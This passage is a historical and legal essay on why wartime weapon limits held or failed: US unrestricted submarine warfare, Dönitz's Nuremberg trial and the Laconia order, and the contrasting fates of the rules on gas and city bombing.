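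Starrett reports that a senior naval officer recalled, twenty years later, getting Roosevelt's permission after the order had gone out. No record from the time confirms this. Even if the recollection is accurate, Roosevelt approved the decision only after it had been made. Frank is right that the lack of records does not prove Roosevelt knew nothing. Civilian leaders never reversed the order, but no one has produced a formal civilian authorisation, which one would expect to find for a step that set aside a ratified treaty.

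Holwitt objects on constitutional grounds, because ratified treaties are part of the supreme law of the United States and officers may recommend policy but not make it. An agreement that restrains AI would also have to specify who may lift the restraint.

Holwitt's claim about Hart is more doubtful. He believes that Hart ordered unrestricted warfare more than three hours before Stark did, which would mean that a fleet commander had set the treaty aside without waiting for Washington. Frank checked Hart's message form and the Asiatic Fleet's war diary, and concluded that Hart sent the order after Stark's authorisation arrived. Frank's timing is probably better because he relies on records of the message itself. The timing does not affect the case for a prepared plan, because Hart had known since October what he would be told to do.

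### Crews trained under Article 22

The planning had involved a few senior officers, while the submarine crews had trained to obey the treaty. Randy Papadopoulos, in *Between Fleet Scouts and Commerce Raiders* (2005), found that in 1940 and 1941 the navy held 35 submarine attack exercises against its own fleet and one against a merchant convoy. In the convoy exercise, off San Diego in January 1940, the merchant ships sailed at 12 or 17 knots, which was fast for such ships, and had destroyers and aircraft to protect them. The exercise taught the crews little about attacking slow, poorly guarded ships.

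Peacetime training also made captains cautious. Submarines stayed deep and moved slowly because warships and aircraft were dangerous to them. In a 1938 exercise, umpires ruled the submarine *Permit* out of action for surfacing within range of the opposing fleet's guns, regardless of whether anyone had seen it. Some captains also believed that other navies could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, although the piracy clause of 1922 had never taken effect.

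Stark's order therefore surprised the people who had to carry it out. Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine *Sealion*, called it "as startling as the Japanese attack". Papadopoulos describes a communications officer who decoded the message and asked his captain what "unrestricted" meant, which the captain did not know. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorisation for unrestricted warfare.

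Habits changed slowly, and a revised doctrine issued in January 1942 still gave priority to warships. In the first six months American submarines attacked 28 warships and 123 merchant ships, but 18 of those merchant ships were troop transports supporting landings, which the old doctrine had also allowed them to attack. The navy replaced captains who were not aggressive enough, and the rest worked out new tactics in combat. They also had faulty torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The navy had never tested the new warhead with a live shot, and crews could not rely on their torpedoes until October 1943.

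The United States had prepared the decision to break the rule but had not prepared the force that would carry it out. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that the navy had planned all along to ignore the treaty, because a navy with that intention would have practised.

### The campaign and its limits

American submarines sank 180 ships in 1942, with seven submarines lost. They sank 335 in 1943, with 15 lost, and 603 in 1944, with 19 lost. Holwitt gives totals of 1,113 merchant ships and 201 warships sunk over the whole war. By the beginning of 1945, almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan, which had gone to war largely to get it.

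Lockwood's figures of February 1946, which he took from Japanese sources, are much higher: 1,944 vessels, including 1,750 merchant ships. His remaining 194 vessels are close to the later count of warships, so nearly all the difference lies in the merchant ships. Small craft probably account for much of it. The later official count left out merchant vessels under 500 tons, and the 1,113 it included averaged about 4,300 tons, the size of a freighter. Lockwood put American losses at 52 submarines and 3,505 men, and Holwitt likewise puts the dead at about 3,500 of the 16,000 who went to sea.

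The merchant ships in the later count totaled about 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping and ended it with 700,000 tons still fit for service. Attacks of all kinds killed some 27,000 of its 122,000 merchant sailors. More people suffered on land, where the loss of imported food contributed to widespread malnutrition, and hunger and related disease killed many Japanese soldiers overseas. Historians disagree about whether the submarines could have forced a surrender alone, but the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. The United States would have given up most of its submarines' contribution to that loss if it had obeyed the rule.

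The navy put nothing in the rule's place. When it reissued its instructions on maritime warfare in April 1944, after more than two years of unrestricted attacks, they still required submarines to obey Article 22. Captains therefore had an order allowing any attack and a manual forbidding most of them, and neither helped with the cases in between.

In January 1943 Dudley Morton, one of the most successful captains, surfaced among the survivors of the transport *Buyo Maru* and had his crew fire on them and their boats. He reasoned that any soldier who reached shore might kill Americans. Many of the people in the water were Indian prisoners of war. According to Holwitt, 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died in the sinking and its aftermath, from gunfire, the torpedo, drowning or fighting in the water. Morton's superiors did not censure him. Holwitt thinks Morton might have done the same under the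 prize rules, but more probably believed that his orders covered the shooting.

Later that year another captain, Slade Cutter, sank three small Japanese fishing boats in three days, leaving no survivors, and was disgusted by it. He asked Lockwood what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him, "let your conscience be your guide." Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains continued.

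## How Nuremberg judged a breach that both sides had committed

Judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried Dönitz at Nuremberg, although the American and British navies had also sunk merchant ships without warning. He faced charges of conspiring to wage aggressive war, waging it, and committing war crimes, including unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. On 1 October 1946 the tribunal acquitted him of conspiracy, convicted him on the other two counts and sentenced him to ten years in prison. It made the same findings about submarine warfare against his superior, Erich Raeder, for the period up to January 1943, when Dönitz replaced him as head of the navy. Raeder received a life sentence, but he had also helped to plan several invasions.

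### What the tribunal found

The tribunal was not prepared, "in the actual circumstances of this case", to hold Dönitz guilty for submarine warfare against armed British merchant ships, the attacks that had done most to end the rule in the Atlantic. It noted that Britain had armed its merchant ships, run them in convoys, had them report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram. The ruling was narrower than a finding that the attacks were lawful. The tribunal gave no view on attacks on unarmed enemy ships, which the German order of 17 October 1939 had also covered.

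The tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the 1936 Protocol by ordering neutral ships sunk without warning inside the German operational zones. Governments had known about such zones since the First World War, it reasoned, but had made no exception for them when they restated the submarine rule in 1922, 1930 and 1936.

The tribunal also rejected Kranzbühler's argument that a submarine's safety came before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. It answered that this might be so, but that a commander who could not rescue the crew must not sink the ship and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope". Root's 1922 draft had included the same requirement. The tribunal applied the rule as written, regardless of whether a navy could obey it and still fight a war on trade.

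The finding on rescue fits poorly with the one on armed ships, because the Protocol's duty to secure the crew applies only to ships the Protocol covers. Kranzbühler argued in his closing speech (Harvard Law School Library trial transcript) that other ships came under a looser duty in the Hague Convention of 1907. That convention required both sides to look for the shipwrecked after an engagement as far as military interests allowed. The tribunal did not say which duty Germany had owed to the crews of armed British ships, who were a large share of the people in the water.

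The most serious accusation was that Dönitz had ordered his captains to kill survivors. The tribunal held that the evidence did not establish this "with the certainty required", but called his orders "undoubtedly ambiguous" and said they deserved the strongest censure. Most of the argument was about one order he sent after a rescue went wrong.

### The Laconia order

On the night of 12 September 1942, in the Atlantic south of the equator, the submarine *U-156* torpedoed the British troopship *Laconia*. The submarine's captain, Hartenstein, then heard people in the water calling for help in Italian. The ship had been carrying up to 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, along with Polish guards, British soldiers, and civilians, including women and children. Hartenstein began taking people aboard and broadcast an uncoded request for help, promising not to attack any ship that came if nobody attacked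 him. Dönitz sent other submarines to join him, and a French warship set out to collect the survivors.

On 16 September an American B-24 bomber from Ascension Island found *U-156* on the surface, towing lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag. Mallison and Mallison print a 1960 letter from the US Air Force's historical division that describes what followed. The submarine did not show a national flag when the aircraft challenged it. The aircrew contacted their base, which knew of no friendly submarines in the area and told them to attack. The bombs damaged the submarine and, according to Kranzbühler, hit one of the lifeboats. The next day an aircraft attacked *U-506*, which was also crowded with survivors. The Mallisons consider the officer who ordered the first attack and the aircraft's commander prima facie guilty of a war crime. The Army Air Forces never investigated.

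Dönitz sent his order to all commanders on 17 September. He told them not to attempt any rescue, including righting capsized lifeboats or handing over food and water. He wrote that rescue conflicted with the most basic purpose of war at sea, "the destruction of enemy ships and crews". Commanders were still to capture captains and chief engineers, and could pick up other people whose statements would be important to the submarine. He ended by telling them to be harsh and to remember that the enemy had no regard for women and children when it bombed German cities.

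The prosecution took the September order as a veiled instruction to murder. It could point to the order's phrase about destroying crews, and to a January 1942 conversation in which Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he would have to order submarines to shoot up lifeboats. But when Hitler raised that idea with Dönitz and Raeder in May, both rejected it and proposed a better torpedo instead, which would kill more of the crew as the ship sank. More than a hundred submarine officers signed a statement that they had not understood the September order as an order to shoot survivors.

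Kranzbühler also argued that a command that had ordered murder would hardly have told its captains to bring back witnesses. He added that the British Admiralty had instructed ships' captains and engineers to disguise themselves as ordinary sailors in the lifeboats, which would have been useless if German crews were shooting everyone. The Admiralty's instruction shows only what the British believed, but they had good reason to find out whether German crews were doing this.

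He was less convincing about the rescue itself, when he told the tribunal that Dönitz had made no distinction between the Italians and the Allied survivors. A report by American naval officers, published by the Navy Department Library, quotes a radio message that contradicts this. *U-507* had kept English women and children aboard overnight before returning them to lifeboats, and Dönitz replied: "Action disapproved. Boat was sent to rescue Italians, not Englishmen and Poles." But Dönitz also turned down a staff officer's suggestion to push survivors overboard. He seems more like a commander who did not much care whether enemy sailors drowned than one who told his captains to shoot them, and the tribunal's verdict of "not proved" seems about right.

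There was also a practical case for forbidding rescue altogether. Even with its deck clear, a submarine needed at least a minute to dive, and an aircraft could cover about six kilometres in that time. Dönitz had warned the captains at the *Laconia* several times to stay ready to submerge, but they kept taking risks. A flat prohibition took the decision away from them. However, concern for the submarines' safety does not explain the order's line about bombed cities, and the American officers thought Dönitz never dispelled the impression that the order was vindictive.

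### A conviction without a penalty

The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the Protocol's rules on neutral ships and on rescue, but it did not punish him for this. It said his sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of the law of submarine warfare. It based this decision on all the facts proved, and named two in particular. One was a British order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak. The other was that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war, which Admiral Nimitz confirmed in written answers.

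Kranzbühler had to argue for the second piece of evidence. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) records the argument of 5 March 1946 over whether he could send Nimitz his questions. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, for the prosecution, objected that the questions were irrelevant. He said that the Americans might have been retaliating, and that whether they had broken the law had no bearing on whether the Germans had. Francis Biddle, the American judge, asked, "How can what any navy did show the proper construction of a law?" Kranzbühler replied that governments make international law by their acts as well as by treaties, and that the term "merchant vessels" in the treaty was ambiguous. He wanted Nimitz to describe the methods the United States had used, not to give his opinion of the treaty.

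The tribunal let him ask. In the American officers' summary, Nimitz answered that submarines in the American war zones had attacked merchant ships without warning, except for hospital ships and ships under safe conduct. He said Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and always tried to attack submarines. As a rule, American submarines did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so meant undue additional danger or would keep the submarine from its mission. They still made many rescues, and some captains gave survivors provisions and life rafts. Nimitz added that submarines had little room for passengers and that Japanese survivors had to be taken aboard by force.

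These answers match the German position on rescue almost point for point. They are much less useful on neutral ships because, as the Mallisons note, the Pacific had almost no neutral shipping apart from Soviet vessels crossing between Siberia and North America. So of the two facts the tribunal named, only the Skagerrak order is a real parallel to the sinking of neutral ships in the German zones, and it covered one strait at night. Kranzbühler claimed that Britain had gone further by using aircraft and submarines without restriction in waters it had publicly declared dangerous only because of mines, but the tribunal did not mention this among its reasons.

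The tribunal also cannot have thought that Allied breaches had provoked the German ones, because Germany gave its orders against neutral ships in January 1940, months before the Skagerrak order and almost two years before the American one. The Allied breaches must have mattered to its decision for some other reason.

The tribunal set aside Dönitz's breaches of submarine law, but not the whole war crimes count. It held him partly responsible for Hitler's Commando Order, under which German forces shot captured raiders, because he had left it in force when he took over the navy. The Mallisons therefore go too far when they conclude that his ten-year sentence rested only on the count of waging aggressive war, and so on nothing more than an officer's regular duties.

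### Three pleas under one name

Lawyers call the argument from the other side's conduct *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The phrase covers three different claims:

- The act was lawful. The other side's conduct shows what the law permits, or its breach released the defendant from the rule. If the court agrees, it acquits.
- The act was unlawful, but nobody should be punished for it when the accusers did the same. If the court agrees, it convicts and withholds the penalty.
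- This court may not judge the defendant at all, because the governments behind it have exempted themselves. If the court agrees, the trial ends without a finding.

Kranzbühler argued that the German attacks were lawful. He told the tribunal that the American navy had acted "strictly within the limit of international law" and that Germany, facing the same problem, had done the same. This argument accused no one, so it was hardly a "you too" defense in the ordinary sense. It was hard for the prosecution to answer, because the most direct reply would have been that the United States had broken the treaty.

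In his closing speech he added that the powers had dropped the 1922 piracy clause when they rewrote the rule in 1930, so they had not meant criminal courts to try breaches. The Mallisons similarly complain that the tribunal applied the Protocol "as if it were a criminal statute".

The judges found a breach but left it unpunished, which does not fit Kranzbühler's argument. If they had accepted that Allied practice settled the meaning of the Protocol, they should have found no breach. Many lawyers have therefore read the decision as accepting the plea against punishment, although Kranzbühler had not made it. Sienho Yee defended this reading in a 2004 article on *tu quoque* as a possible defence to crimes, prosecution and punishment.

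*Between show-trials and Utopia* (2019), a reply to Yee in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, concludes that the plea is legally void because it attacks the accuser's hypocrisy without rebutting the accusation. It adds that courts should still take the underlying complaint seriously, since the plea can make a prosecution look like a show trial to the public. The article also considers whether the judges might have accepted Kranzbühler's view of how states make law, but rejects this because it reads Biddle's memoirs as showing that moral discomfort and a fear of plain inconsistency guided the judgment. Biddle was the judge who had doubted in March that American practice could matter.

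"Void" is too strong a description of what courts have done, though it may be right as a statement of what the law ought to be. The article itself also cites a 1948 case in which an American court at Nuremberg tried the German general Otto Wöhler for using prisoners of war to build field positions in the combat area. The court held that the Allies' similar use of German prisoners was a reason to reduce his punishment, but not a defence. Dönitz's judges seem to have done much the same, except that they reduced the penalty for the breach to nothing.

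The tribunal withheld the penalty for the deaths of sailors on neutral ships in the Bristol Channel in January 1940 because of what Britain and the United States had done to other people. Neither the sailors nor their governments had ordered anything in the Skagerrak. Accepting the plea against punishment means overlooking them and treating the breach as a matter between the two navies. The plea is still attractive, because a government that jails an enemy for an order it gave itself seems to apply the law only to the loser.

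The Mallisons criticize the finding on neutral ships for the opposite reason, arguing that there was no breach. They write that the Protocol does not mention zones, which is as consistent with zones being lawful as with their being forbidden. They also consider it unworkable for the same zone to be lawful against enemy merchant ships but unlawful against neutral ones, since both often sailed in the same convoys. They blame the British prosecutors for letting the tribunal rely on a false account when they knew or should have known how thoroughly Britain had drawn neutral shipping into its war effort.

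The complaint about the prosecutors is partly justified, at least for the period after Britain introduced its warrant scheme. The argument from silence is weaker, because the Protocol states a general rule and lists two exceptions, which suggests that anything not listed stays under the rule. The tribunal also did not hold that zones were lawful against enemy ships. It excused the attacks on armed British ships because of how Britain was using them, and that reason would have applied equally outside a zone.

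### Later rulings on the plea

In January 2000, the court that tried crimes from the wars in Yugoslavia rejected *tu quoque* in the *Kupreškić* case, the trial of Bosnian Croats over an attack on a Muslim village. According to the 2019 article, the judges cited the duty in the Geneva Conventions to respect the rules "in all circumstances", and stressed that no tribunal after the Second World War had accepted the plea. Appeal judges repeated in 2008 and 2009 that arguments from reciprocity are no defence to serious violations of humanitarian law, according to IRMCT's *Tu quoque*, a digest of rulings by the Yugoslavia tribunal and its successor court.

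These rulings reject the claim that one side's crimes release the other from the rules. They do not address Kranzbühler's argument that neither side had committed a crime. They also concern only guilt, leaving open whether a judge may consider the enemy's conduct in sentencing, as Dönitz's and Wöhler's judges did.

A court today might still admit evidence like Nimitz's answers. In the *Karadžić* appeal of 2019, the judges said that a court may admit evidence of an adversary's crimes, depending on its purpose and on whether it tends to refute the charges. Kranzbühler offered Nimitz's answers to show what the treaty meant, a purpose that could justify admitting them. A defendant who offered the same answers only to embarrass the Americans would fail the test.

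### The captains who killed survivors

Allied courts showed no such leniency towards Germans who had killed people in the water. In March 1944 the submarine *U-852*, under Captain Eck, sank the *Peleus*, a Greek ship chartered by the British government. For about five hours the submarine's crew fired machine guns and threw grenades at the survivors and the floating wreckage. Three survivors lived through about a month at sea and gave evidence.

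The defence argued mainly to the British military court that the crew had to destroy the wreckage so that aircraft would not find it and hunt the submarine down. But an experienced submarine commander called by the defence testified that the approved way to avoid pursuit was to leave at high speed. The court convicted all the accused and sentenced Eck and two other officers to death. Eck did not claim that the *Laconia* order had required the killings.

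The British prosecutors at that trial said explicitly that they were not accusing the men of sinking a merchant ship without warning. They charged only the killing, and so left out the accusation for which the defence could most easily have proved that the prosecutors' own side had done the same.

A British court also tried Captain Moehle, who briefed submarine commanders at Kiel before they sailed. When commanders asked him what the *Laconia* order meant, he told them a story he had heard from Dönitz's staff about a submarine captain who had passed a raft of British airmen in the Bay of Biscay. Headquarters had afterwards told the captain that he should have killed the airmen if he could not capture them. The court accepted that examples like this amounted to an order to kill, and convicted Moehle.

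According to the report of the trial, *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), the *Laconia* order was legal if it was an order not to rescue survivors because rescue would endanger the submarine, and clearly illegal if it was an order to kill them. This is hard to reconcile with the Nuremberg judgment, which had held that orders not to rescue violated the Protocol even if rescue was impossible. Both can be right only if they concern different kinds of ship, a distinction neither court drew. A captain who has lawfully sunk an armed merchant ship may have to leave her crew behind, but he should not have sunk a protected ship in the first place.

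The Allies had also killed shipwreck survivors. After the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943, American aircraft and torpedo boats attacked Japanese soldiers who had escaped a destroyed convoy in lifeboats and rafts. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called this a grisly task but a military necessity, because the men could have swum ashore and joined the garrison on New Guinea. The Mallisons reject this excuse because the treaties already allow for military necessity and still forbid killing the shipwrecked. Nobody stood trial, although Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, had said in 1945 that treaty violations "are crimes whether the United States does them or whether Germany does them".

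The complaint against the court is strongest here, but it gives Eck no defence, because American killings of survivors in the Pacific did not make his killings lawful. Eck and Dönitz were probably treated differently because of how openly the Allies had adopted the practice at issue in each case. The British and American high commands had both ordered attacks without warning and were prepared to say so to a tribunal. Neither had issued a general order to shoot survivors, so their prosecutors could condemn such shootings without condemning their own governments' stated policy.

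### What is left of the rule

The Protocol survived the war as law. The tribunal found breaches of it even though all the main naval powers had stopped obeying it, so the tribunal cannot have thought that violations by both sides had repealed the Protocol. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 strengthened the separate duty towards survivors. After each engagement the parties must "without delay take all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A submarine can obey this duty more easily than the 1936 rule, because it applies after a sinking, requires only what is possible, and does not require the captain to let the target go.

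The US Navy's current handbook for commanders still cites the Protocol but allows broad exceptions. A submarine may sink an enemy merchant ship without first getting the crew to safety if the ship is in convoy, helps enemy intelligence, serves as a naval auxiliary or carries weapons beyond what it needs against pirates and terrorists. It may also do so if the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and obeying the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or keep it from its mission. Danger to the submarine and interference with its mission closely resemble the reasons Nimitz gave for not rescuing survivors. If a lone submarine faced a country that ran its shipping as Britain did in 1940, this last exception would probably cover most encounters.

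The ban on killing survivors has kept more of its force, although governments can still dispute whom it covers. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs, then killed two survivors with another strike. Critics cited the Defense Department's own law of war manual, which gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Without disputing the ban, supporters of the strike argued that the two men did not count as shipwrecked because they were still trying to save the boat and its cargo.

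## Why gas was withheld while merchant ships and cities were attacked

The treaty that Root drafted at Washington in 1922 covered both poison gas and submarines, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. Governments later renewed each rule in a separate agreement. In the Second World War, the submarine rule and an understanding against bombing cities both broke down, but the main enemies in Europe made no significant use of gas against each other. These were the same governments fighting the same war, so part of the explanation probably lies in the weapons or in how governments had drawn the limits.

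### The Geneva Protocol

An earlier ban on gas, an 1899 declaration forbidding projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, had failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and soon all sides were firing gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's total deaths.

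The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 closed this gap by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". At Poland's suggestion, the negotiators added bacteriological weapons to the ban. The Protocol banned only use, and Zanders (2025) stresses in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that states remained free to develop, produce and stockpile gas. NTI notes that the Protocol also had no provisions for verification.

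The parties to the Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as making the Protocol a contract, so that a state that used gas released its enemy from the ban. Many governments made this explicit in reservations. According to the list of parties in the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating...* (1925), France, the Soviet Union and Britain each made two reservations. The first bound them only towards other parties, and the second released them from the ban towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. In effect, they had promised not to use gas first. Germany ratified in 1929 without a reservation. According to *Primary Documents*, the United States and Japan were the main powers that had not ratified before the war.

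Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the war, and Germany also developed nerve agents. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan, but neither invasion took place. German and Polish troops used gas in a few incidents in Poland, perhaps by accident or without authorization.

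The chief exception on the battlefield was Japan's use of gas against China, which had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Scharre and Lamberth write that Japan used small amounts. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, calls the use extensive and dates it from July 1937. Morrow is probably more accurate, since he relied on specialist histories of chemical warfare and classed the Japanese violations as major and frequent. Germany also used gas in the Holocaust to murder captive civilians, who had no means of retaliating.

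### From Warsaw to Berlin

No treaty on bombing from the air was as specific as the Protocol. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" towns but did not account for bombers, against which almost any city would be defenceless. In 1923 lawyers drafted fuller rules, which allowed more bombing near the front line than behind it, but governments never adopted them. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that their opponents would do the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

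Germany was soon bombing Polish cities heavily, and argued that Warsaw was not an undefended city. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in return, against a factory at Ohlau.

Germany was much more careful with Britain. Hitler forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless the British attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but left targets on land alone because of the risk to civilians. In May 1940, German bombers struck Rotterdam and killed about 1,000 Dutch civilians, although Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain responded by bombing oil plants, railways and factories in German cities, including Hamburg, Cologne and Essen. It aimed at military targets, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the cities indiscriminately. Germany replied with small raids, and Hitler reserved for himself any decision on "terror attacks as measures of reprisal".

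On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin. Hitler threatened in a speech to "eradicate" British cities, and Germany began the Blitz, its bombing campaign against London. The Royal Air Force later estimated that it had destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than twenty German cities.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the collapse on accident, miscalculation and emotion. That describes the last step well, but Britain had deliberately given up its limit on land targets three months earlier. By August 1940 the two air forces were trying to bomb factories inside cities without hitting the rest of the city, which crews could not reliably do at night.

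### Four explanations

Perhaps governments keep limits on weapons they can do without. Gas would then be the easiest to give up and submarines among the hardest, which is what happened. Gas forced soldiers to fight in masks, but it killed few who had them. The British planned to use explosives rather than gas on the beaches if German troops landed, because they expected explosives to work better. American submarines, by contrast, largely cut Japan off from its oil.

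The bombing of cities does not fit this pattern. Scharre and Lamberth judge it largely ineffective, since civilian morale did not collapse, yet both sides kept it up. Commanders may have believed in it at the time. Hugh Trenchard, a former head of the Royal Air Force, had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. But gas had advocates too. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet wanted bombers to drop gas and explosives on cities together, and civilians without masks would have been far more vulnerable than soldiers. The British invasion plan called for gas against occupied ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. Low military value can explain why armies did not gas each other, but not why air forces that were already bombing cities did not add gas.

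Fear of retaliation is a better explanation than law for why gas was withheld. If fear was the reason, countries would hold back against enemies who could respond with the same weapon, but not against those who couldn't. Japan used gas against China but not against the United States, and Germany bombed Warsaw months before it bombed London. The law had little to do with Japan's decision, because neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Both had signed the rule limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships, but the United States abandoned it on the first day of their war.

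But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate. At sea, Germany had little fear of retaliation. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner notes that a state can gain by dropping a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if its enemy drops the rule too. Morrow classes German submarine warfare against the Western Allies as such a case, but not the American campaign against Japan, because American supply ships in the Pacific were exposed to attack. Japan did not end up using its submarines against Allied shipping, but the United States could not have counted on that in December 1941. It is also unclear whether fear of retaliation kept the United States from using gas in 1945, when Japan could do little harm to American cities.

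Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, proposed a third explanation. Opponents who cannot negotiate may still settle on a focal point, a boundary so simple that each can expect the other to recognise it. Schelling called "no gas" "simple and unambiguous", whereas "some gas" would raise the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. A rule could allow gas only against soldiers, or only by the defender, but each side would have to guess which rule the other had in mind. If they first guessed wrong, they might lose the chance of any limit.

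This explanation predicts all three outcomes. The limit on bombing depended on what a crew was aiming at and how far it missed, and the submarine rule depended on the undefined term "merchant vessel" and on how the ship behaved. The explanation does less well with the decisions that ended the limits. Britain's refusal to bomb German soil was about as simple as "no gas", and Britain deliberately gave it up. Confusion about the boundary was not the reason the American navy dropped the submarine rule. And when troops in Poland crossed the boundary on gas, no retaliation followed. A clear boundary helps a government recognise a violation, but the government still has to decide whether to respond.

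The political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to explain that decision in a 1994 article on inadvertent escalation. According to Wikisum's *Legro*, a summary by graduate students, he argued that it depends on military culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about how it should fight. A force treats an enemy's accident as a reason to escalate if escalation leads to the kind of war it already prefers, and otherwise overlooks it. The Royal Air Force had invested heavily in long-range bombers, while the German air force mainly supported the army. So Britain retaliated at once for the mistake over London, although Hitler had ignored similar British mistakes. The British navy saw submarines as useful for gathering intelligence and hunting other submarines, so it did not respond in kind when a German submarine broke the rule on merchant ships. Gas suited neither British bombing nor German land tactics,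 so both sides overlooked incidents that could have served as an excuse to use it.

Of the four explanations, only Legro's cultural one accounts for the incidents that did not lead to escalation. It fits the American navy poorly, though. That navy had trained its submarines mainly for use against warships, so by Legro's argument it should have been slow to attack trade, but its leaders had decided to do so before the war began. Britain's order to sink ships in the Skagerrak is a similar case. Both navies overrode their submariners' habits once they needed to sink merchant ships. Culture probably matters most when an event is ambiguous and the gain from escalating is uncertain. It is also hard to separate from military value, because much of a service's culture consists of beliefs about which weapons win wars.

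### Total bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth combine several of these ideas into two tests. A limit is *desirable* if states think the weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. A weapon can be horrible because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately, upsets the political order, or makes a crisis more dangerous. A limit is *feasible* if states know exactly what it forbids, can comply with it, and can tell whether others are complying, and if only a few countries need to take part. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most in whether states want a limit, and that states keep to one in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy's retaliation.

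By these tests, the submarine rule failed mainly because submarines could not follow it and remain useful. The limit on bombing was unclear, and a bomber crew that lost its way could break it by accident. A government could keep its gas in depots under central control, and its enemy would notice if it used any. This may be why the Protocol did not need inspectors.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from a longer list of cases that total bans usually outlast rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. They count gas, exploding bullets, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions as successes for total bans, and submarines and bombing as failures for partial rules. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim. They accept that complicated rules can work when there are only two parties and the rules limit what each may build in peacetime, as in the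 US-Soviet missile treaties.

The claim is plausible, but gas is weaker evidence for it than it seems. For states that made reservations, the Protocol always permitted possession, and it permitted use against non-parties and against an enemy that had used gas first. Britain and Germany appeared to observe a total ban only because neither used gas first. Scharre and Lamberth also point out that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look like simple bans but have complicated exceptions in their definitions.

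A larger difficulty is that governments choose which weapons to ban. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that submarines might have been easier to control if states had tried to ban them entirely, but states did try in 1899, 1921 and 1930, and each time some refused because they wanted the weapon. If governments accept total bans mostly on weapons they do not much need, those bans will last longer whether or not the simplicity of a total ban helps. Scharre and Lamberth concede that many successful limits apply to weapons that are not very effective.

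### What three cases cannot separate

Of the three limits, only the one on gas held, and all four explanations predict that it would hold between Britain and Germany. Gas offered little advantage against troops with masks, both countries could retaliate with it, the boundary between using it and not using it was simple, and neither country's forces wanted to use it. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, or all four might have been needed. To find out, one would need to examine a war in which a weapon had only some of these features, such as a very useful weapon with an equally simple boundary.

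The three cases are also not independent, because the same few governments made most of the decisions and what happened to one limit affected the others. German sinkings in the Atlantic made it easier for Americans to accept their own submarine campaign, and the destruction of cities may have changed what each side feared from gas. Japan also surrendered before the United States had to decide whether to use gas in an invasion, which might have been the hardest test of the limit on gas.

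In the First World War, the fourth case, Britain and Germany could also both produce gas, but they used it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in 1915 nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve, which makes military value the important difference. But the 1899 declaration also had a gap that the Protocol later closed, so the same history could also support Schelling's argument for simple boundaries.

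### Morrow's record of twentieth-century wars

James Morrow's study of the laws of war uses a much larger sample, covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, 48 in all by Lamberth and Scharre's count. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset, in which each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine subjects, such as prisoners, gas, bombing or conduct at sea. The researchers scored the seriousness and frequency of violations, each from 1 to 4, and Morrow used the two scores to sort the cases into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent noncompliance.

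Morrow's figures for pairs of enemies allow a direct comparison of the three limits:

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | Neither side broke the rules | One side did | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 79 | 14 | 9 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 12 | 22 | 16 |

Neither side broke the rules on gas in 77 percent of the pairs, compared with about a quarter for bombing and for conduct at sea. The real gap is probably smaller, because Morrow counted a state as fully compliant if the specialist histories reported no use of gas, even if it had none, on the assumption that it could have made some. But he left states without aircraft out of the bombing figures, and wars without naval fighting out of the figures for conduct at sea. The sea category is also much broader than the submarine rule and includes, for example, seizing enemy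 merchant ships at the start of a war.

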